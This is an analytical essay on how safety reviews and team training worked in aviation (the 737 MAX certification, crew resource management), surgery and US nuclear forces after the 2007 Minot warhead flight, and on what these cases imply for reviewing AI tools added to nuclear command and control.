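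Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes how little margin for error there was on the night of the collision. One controller was handling both the airliners and the helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at once, although enough staff were present to split the job. The last safeguard was the helicopter crew's assurance that they could see the airliner. This arrangement had worked so often that the controller had little reason to doubt it. The NTSB, which Homendy chairs, made 50 recommendations but cannot compel anyone to follow them. In July 2026 she issued another statement about those still open.

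### Why crew training is hard to judge

In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed in Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. Rogers (2024), in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management*, writes that the captain failed to take in what his crew told him and that the crew were not assertive enough. Airlines now give crews regular training, known as crew resource management, in which junior members practise speaking up and captains practise listening. Much of the training takes place in simulators, where instructors can stage a failure and then review the crew's decisions with them.

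Studies of this training generally find that crews like it, learn from it and communicate better in the simulator afterwards. They have had much less success in showing that it prevents crashes, mainly because crashes are so rare. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new course halved that rate, researchers would need more than 120 million flights with crews who had taken the course, or about three years of the world's airline traffic, and as many with crews who had not.

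Regulators who require the training are therefore inferring that it probably prevents some crashes, because poor communication has contributed to many crashes and the training improves communication. Both premises have good support, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### How the 737 MAX passed its review

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. The FAA then asked a team from nine countries and the European Union, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the aircraft. The team had 28 members and a chairman who had once led the NTSB. None of its members from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX.

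The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier models, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to make it feel like the older models. If a sensor on the nose indicated that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down in normal flight.

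Boeing relied mainly on the pilot to protect against this. Its engineers assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move slightly more than one degree, which the pilot could easily correct. After eight seconds it would have moved more than two degrees. The further the stabiliser moves and the faster the aircraft is flying, the harder it is to turn the stabiliser back by hand.

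The review team found no studies that supported the four seconds. The figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The three-second reaction time dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. Boeing did not have to justify its assumption, because the FAA's guidance required a justification only if a manufacturer assumed pilots would recognise a fault in under one second.

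Boeing also changed MCAS after assessing its safety. The assessment covered the original design, which was meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended the system to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive, but did not update the assessment. Its engineers had concluded that high speed was the critical case, and that several false activations would be no worse than one because the pilot would correct the stabiliser after each.

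Nobody considered the whole sequence of events. A faulty nose sensor sets off several other cockpit alarms, which could distract a crew from noticing the stabiliser, but Boeing's analysis did not adequately allow for this. The rules for updating an old design required reviewers to look at the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, so reviewers had no obvious reason to reconsider them, even though they now controlled something new. Boeing studied a worse case, in which one sensor was lost and the other was wrong, and rated it catastrophic. It assumed this covered lesser failures, and missed how dangerous a single false reading had become. The pilots had little chance of compensating for these oversights, because MCAS had been taken out of the draft of their operating manual.

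The FAA was badly placed to notice because it had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, which it oversaw with a staff of 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they were responsible for five families of aircraft. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. The review team found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were making decisions on the FAA's behalf.

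Some news reports went further than the review. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that Boeing had withheld key information from the FAA. The review team described information scattered across many documents and sent to people in separate groups, so that almost nobody could see what MCAS had become. The team thought closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but it made that judgment in hindsight and had only preliminary accident reports. Its evidence about the certification is much firmer, because it spent two weeks going through Boeing's files.

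The people involved mostly followed the rules. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had correctly applied the process for updating an old design, and its chairman warned that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for stopping a runaway stabiliser, but this still relied on the crew to rescue the aircraft. The second crash came four months later. In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree.

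### Surgery and the value of a comparison group

Surgery is the only one of these fields in which researchers have compared places that had the training with places that did not. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues studied a programme introduced in 2006 by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans. The programme adapted crew resource management from aviation. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over risks and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Coaches telephoned every quarter for a year to check whether the teams were following these practices.

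The briefings gave teams a last chance to stop before the first incision. Some teams discovered that a patient was on blood thinners. In an earlier study, other teams found that the right size of implant was not in the room.

The study used data from 108 hospitals and 182,409 operations. In the 74 hospitals that had the training, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 percent in a year. In the 34 that were still waiting for it, they fell by 7 percent, which could have been due to chance. Without this comparison group, the whole 18 percent fall would have seemed to be the result of the training.

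The comparison is also imperfect because the two groups of hospitals started with different death rates. Deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. The trained hospitals' extra improvement, two deaths per 1,000, is therefore exactly as large as the initial gap between the groups. Hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year even without help. Neily and colleagues dealt with this by comparing hospitals that had similar death rates, sizes and types of patient at the start. The advantage was smaller in this comparison, but deaths still fell about 50 percent faster in the trained hospitals, with a plausible range from 10 percent faster to about twice as fast.

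Two further results suggest that the programme itself reduced deaths. Mortality fell by another 0.5 deaths per 1,000 operations for each quarter that a hospital spent in the programme, and it fell further in hospitals that reported more thorough briefings. But the order of training depended partly on which hospitals felt ready, and those may have been about to improve anyway.

*Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training* (2016) reports a later trial that assigned hospitals at random. All 31 hospitals already used checklists, and 16 of them received team training. Major complications and deaths fell from 8.8 to 5.5 percent of patients in the hospitals with the training and from 7.9 to 5.4 percent in the 15 without it. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, though it was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

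*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, attributes this to the trial's method, because staff knew they were in a study. That could have made the hospitals without training try harder, which would have hidden an effect of the training. It is at least as likely that the checklists had already delivered most of the benefit and the training added little. The review also describes a hospital programme after which mortality fell from 2.7 to 1 percent within nine months, then rose to 1.5 percent a year later.

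The evidence for simulation in the operating room has the same gap as the evidence for crew training in aviation. Sarwani, Sulaiman and O'Keeffe (2025), in *The Impact of Multidisciplinary In Situ Simulation-Based Team Training*, note that there is sufficient evidence that simulation improves teams' attitudes and skills, and set out to find whether patients also do better. Together, the surgical studies suggest that team training can save lives where teamwork is poor and the coaching continues, but that simple before-and-after figures exaggerate its effect. Most of the evidence from submarines, reactors and airlines consists of such figures.

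### What the successful programmes share

A few features recur in the programmes with the best records. Most have not been tested separately, so they are reasonable lessons rather than proven causes.

**Someone who is not responsible for the schedule can stop the work.** In SUBSAFE, an engineer or a safety officer can keep a finished submarine in port. The NRC can close a reactor, which gives INPO's private criticism more force. Many of the people who approved the MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing, which needed to sell it. The FAA had the formal authority to refuse, but too few of its engineers understood MCAS for the agency to know that it should.

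**Missing evidence counts against approval.** A SUBSAFE auditor who cannot find the record of a weld must treat the weld as unproven, however good it may be. By contrast, the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds lasted for decades because nobody had to produce evidence for it.

**People can report mistakes safely, and somebody has to respond.** Aviation's confidential reports revealed that pilots were ignoring terrain alerts, which inspecting the equipment would not have found. The collision in Washington shows that responding to reports matters just as much. Before it happened, the FAA had records of thousands of close encounters and warnings from its own controllers, but it did not move the helicopter route.

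**Reviewers assume a failure and ask what happens next.** The European stress tests assumed a loss of power and found four reactors where operators would have less than an hour to respond. If the 737 MAX's reviewers had assumed a false sensor reading and a crew that took half a minute to understand it, they would have had to ask what MCAS could do in that time.

**These programmes kept training and checking after their first successes.** The veterans' hospitals had a year of coaching, and reactor crews return to the simulator every few weeks. After two decades, SUBSAFE's managers looked for faults in their own programme without waiting to lose another submarine, and found that it was slipping.

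The scope of a review also matters, though a narrow review is not necessarily weak. SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery, but it covers every pipe, valve and weld they depend on, old or new. The reviewers of the MAX had a whole airliner to review but concentrated on what had changed.

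## Why reviews fail, and whether their lessons apply to nuclear command

Checks and drills have probably made submarines, reactors and airliners safer, but people who study accidents disagree about whether nuclear forces can benefit in the same way. Some evidence comes from the American nuclear forces, which a series of expert panels examined between 2007 and 2014. The last panel found many of the faults that the first had reported.

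### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that technologies are prone to disaster when they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. When a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

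Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick took a more hopeful view, known as high-reliability theory. They studied organisations that had few accidents despite serious hazards, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rates to technical skill, constant training, backups and a habit of looking for small errors before they grow. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can stop a landing.

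Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. These are some of the main differences, adapted from a table of his that Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| How important is safety? | Leaders put it first | It competes with other goals |
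| Do backups help? | They can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They often cause accidents by adding complexity and encouraging risks |
| Does training work? | Constant drills keep performance high | Nobody can train for what they have not imagined or will not discuss |
| Do organisations learn? | Yes, from accidents and simulations | Denial and faulty reporting get in the way |

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the history of nuclear forces better than the optimists' view did, even though these forces had discipline and money, and no weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. In formerly classified archives, he found many close calls. Nuclear-armed bombers lost their way and flew into the Soviet warning net, and Air Force officers tampered with missiles to be able to launch them without orders.

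Safety competed with other goals. According to Borrie, the United States kept its ageing Titan II missiles longer than was safe because they were useful bargaining chips in arms talks. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool that pierced one of them, and the missile exploded in its silo, though the warhead did not detonate.

Sagan also argued that safeguards can create danger. The Air Force used to keep a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or communications had failed. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as it would in a Soviet attack.

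In 2004 he extended the argument to guards at nuclear sites. Each extra guard might help a thief. If one in a thousand would, doubling the force from 50 to 100 raises the chance of having at least one accomplice from about 5 to 10 percent. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to stay alert, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. An AI tool that double-checked missile warnings could make officers careless in the same way.

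La Porte replied that Sagan had misrepresented his group's work, which described how some organisations behaved and never promised that good management could prevent every accident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticised both camps. Perrow's theory predicts many accidents with aircraft and nuclear weapons, but both have good safety records. Oil refineries and chemical plants, which he rated as less risky, have many accidents. The optimists' favourite examples are also easier cases than they seem. Air traffic control is safe largely because it is loosely coupled, with enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake.

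Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's close calls could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. A better test is whether the same faults return after someone has reported them, which should rarely happen if the more optimistic reading is right.

### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. Nobody on board knew they were there. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how this happened.

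The Air Force was moving cruise missiles in racks of six, with the warheads removed. Maintenance staff at Minot decided to replace one rack with another whose parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' daily worksheets, so a crew went to collect the original rack, which still held its warheads.

Four groups should then have checked what was in the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the rack, the crew chief at the aircraft and the flight crew. None did so properly. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but the tow crew, to save time, did not wait that long before starting to hitch up the trailer. The Air Force had stopped requiring signatures and serial numbers at each handover of bomber weapons. Some staff did not think that "verify" meant they had to look. Workers had once marked racks of harmless missiles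 with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 Minot was marking them with a single sheet of paper.

The four checks were not independent, because each group had the same reason to believe the missiles were harmless and could assume that another group had looked. The tow crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

This was a gradual slide in standards, hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because nothing about it was complex or fast. Inspectors had failed to notice the slide, and their readiness inspections sometimes required a base to prepare only one aircraft. The Defense Science Board also found that for at least a decade the Pentagon had received credible reports of declining attention to nuclear work, with little lasting response. In 1995, for instance, a committee had warned that the bomber force would soon lose its nuclear experience unless commanders deliberately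 renewed it.

### The reviews of 2008 and 2014

In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had sent Taiwan four nose-section assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The Air Force's civilian head and its top general lost their jobs, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to lead a wider review.

*The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), the first report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, found that nobody senior in the Air Force "owned" the nuclear mission. Since the Cold War, leaders had made many changes that each seemed unremarkable. They had moved bombers into a command run mainly for fighters, assigned more junior people to nuclear posts and replaced surprise inspections with scheduled ones. Units prepared hard for each inspection and then relaxed.

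The second report covered the whole Pentagon. According to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009), Schlesinger complained of a "distressing degree of inattention" among senior officials, though his panel thought the Navy had done a credible job of looking after its weapons.

Some of the recommendations had little to do with safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that the review drifted from fixing problems into promoting nuclear weapons, partly because Gates had defined its task broadly. The first report recommended small wargames "aimed at shaping internal attitudes on nuclear weapons". A state that wants accurate results from its crisis exercises should not also use them to shape attitudes.

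The Air Force responded quickly. In January 2009 the task force's executive director told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force had been "immensely responsive" to the first report's 33 recommendations. It created a new command for its bombers and long-range missiles, tightened its procedures and carried out far more inspections.

By 2014, cheating on tests by missile officers and by staff sailors at a Navy reactor training unit had prompted another independent review. It was led by Larry Welch, a retired general who had chaired the inquiry into the Minot flight, and John Harvey, a retired admiral. In their report for the Department of Defense (2014), they credited the earlier reforms with significant improvements. But crews told them that many key recommendations had only "marginal impact", and they found that leaders' attention had soon waned. They again blamed the lack of a clear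 owner for the nuclear mission.

One remedy, the more rigorous inspections that Schlesinger's panel had called for in 2008, had become a problem too. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar events, which took more than 100 days. A single minor error could fail a whole unit, so commanders added procedures to keep errors from recurring. One senior sergeant complained that showing inspectors the work was correct took longer than the work itself. The missile officers cheated on tests that had come to decide their careers, although the reviewers did not accept that pressure as an excuse.

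The programme for checking that staff were fit to handle nuclear weapons had developed the same problem. Bases suspended people from nuclear duty over outside dental appointments or a sprained ankle, so some of the most conscientious staff went without treatment they needed. This illustrates Sagan's point about safeguards.

The evidence is limited because the reviewers relied heavily on what crews told them and could not confirm, for example, that training had become worse. There is also no public record of another flight like the one in 2007, so the reforms may have fixed the most urgent problem. But the deeper problems returned because each reform depended on senior leaders' attention, which faded as the embarrassment did.

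The Pentagon did track its response to the 2014 reviews. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, counts 247 actions arising from them, of which 165 had been completed by May 2021. For many of the actions, the Pentagon judged success mainly by a staff survey with missing data and few replies. A separate 2015 review of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) had made 13 recommendations. Officials proposed closing four of the five still open because work on them was under way, although some of the problems remained.

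### What nuclear command can borrow from airlines

The Minot case suggests that aviation's lessons apply best to storage, maintenance and software, where people usually have time to check. They apply least in the minutes after a missile warning.

Airlines can learn from some 40 million flights a year, while nuclear forces have few incidents to study. A Chatham House list that Borrie reproduces has only 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, and several were political crises with no technical failure. Nuclear forces can partly make up for this lack of data by counting small lapses. If crews skip a check on one weapons move in five, an auditor who watches 20 moves unannounced has a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one skipped check. In a warning centre, auditors could count how often officers act before a second sensor has reported. Such counts show whether each safeguard is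 working, but not how often all of them would fail together.

Outside researchers can study airline accidents, but secrecy keeps them from checking most claims about nuclear safety. A state can still track its own repairs. One of the two 2014 reviews was secret, as was the 2015 review of NC3, but GAO could still publish how many of their recommendations remained open. Congress could ask for the same count for the 2024 fail-safe review without revealing any specific weakness.

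**The power to stop.** A regulator can ground an airliner, but no safety official could take a country's whole nuclear deterrent out of service without violating the requirement that its weapons always work when ordered. Officials can withdraw one component, as Cheney did with the SRAM-A missile in 1990. A new AI tool should be the easiest component to withdraw, provided the system it replaced still works and the crews still know how to use it.

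To report mistakes, nuclear crews would need an office like the one at NASA that takes pilots' reports, staffed by people with security clearances but no say over anyone's career. The 2014 reviewers advised commanders to correct errors before considering punishment. That advice would be hard to follow after an embarrassing failure like the Minot flight, which ended several commanders' careers. Protection for people who report mistakes would have to exclude deliberate acts such as cheating or sabotage.

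**An adversary.** A rival would study safety reports on nuclear command to find weaknesses, a risk that airlines do not face from hazards such as mountains. Red teams can imitate a rival, but someone must decide which of their findings to act on. According to the 2014 review, guards at nuclear bases faced mock attackers who were highly capable and knew everything about the site. The Pentagon turned each weakness they found into a new requirement, until the missile bases needed more guards than they could supply and operated under waivers for years.

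Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart to allow time to correct mistakes, and the closest equivalent in nuclear command is a longer wait before a decision to launch. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) argues that the United States could reasonably delay its response to a surprise nuclear attack for many hours, and should drop launch under attack except at times of extreme alert. Davis is a former senior Pentagon official who supports modernising the arsenal, so support for such a delay extends beyond advocates of disarmament. A country whose forces might not survive a first strike would find the delay much harder to accept.

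Reviews of nuclear command can also be independent, but independence doesn't guarantee results. The 2008 and 2014 panels were fairly independent and often blunt, but they could only advise. A fail-safe review would gain most from having the kind of power over individual components that SUBSAFE's officials have over a submarine.

### What AI changes

Under the rules in force in 2014, a team from outside the armed services inspected each nuclear unit once every 54 months. An AI tool that its supplier updated every three months would go through 18 versions in that time. The Pentagon was also slow to fix problems, taking nearly seven years to complete two-thirds of the actions from the 2014 reviews. After that long, a recommendation about one model's faults would apply to software no longer in use.

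Reviewers should spend less effort on judging a particular model and more on the rules for changing it. They could specify which tests each new version has to pass, who may approve it and how quickly crews must be able to return to the old one. If the supplier releases versions faster than the state can test them, the state should skip some versions rather than use them untested.

The other problem is that reviewers may lack expertise. The 1995 committee found that the Pentagon did not know enough to be a "smart customer" of the Energy Department, which designs and builds its warheads. The Energy Department was at least part of the same government. The people who understand a commercial AI model best usually work for the company selling it, so reviewers may have to rely on the company's own tests. The FAA similarly left much of the approval of the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees.

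A government could employ its own specialists to test the model without the supplier's help. It could also pay a rival company to look for faults, as the American weapons laboratories examine each other's warhead designs. A rival has a good reason to find faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them, so the government would still need people who can judge the results.

Even experts may struggle to understand the whole system. Davis wrote in 2019 that NC3 increasingly depended on software too complex for anyone ever to verify fully. In testimony that year, General Hyten praised the existing system's reliability but also said he could not effectively explain it, because it dated back 50 years and had grown along several different paths, according to Hayes. Engineers who add AI to such a system will find it hard to predict how the addition will affect the rest of it.

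AI may help reviewers too, for example by searching years of maintenance records for signs that crews are cutting corners. But a simple program written without AI would have caught the original error at Minot by comparing the movement plan with the daily worksheets.
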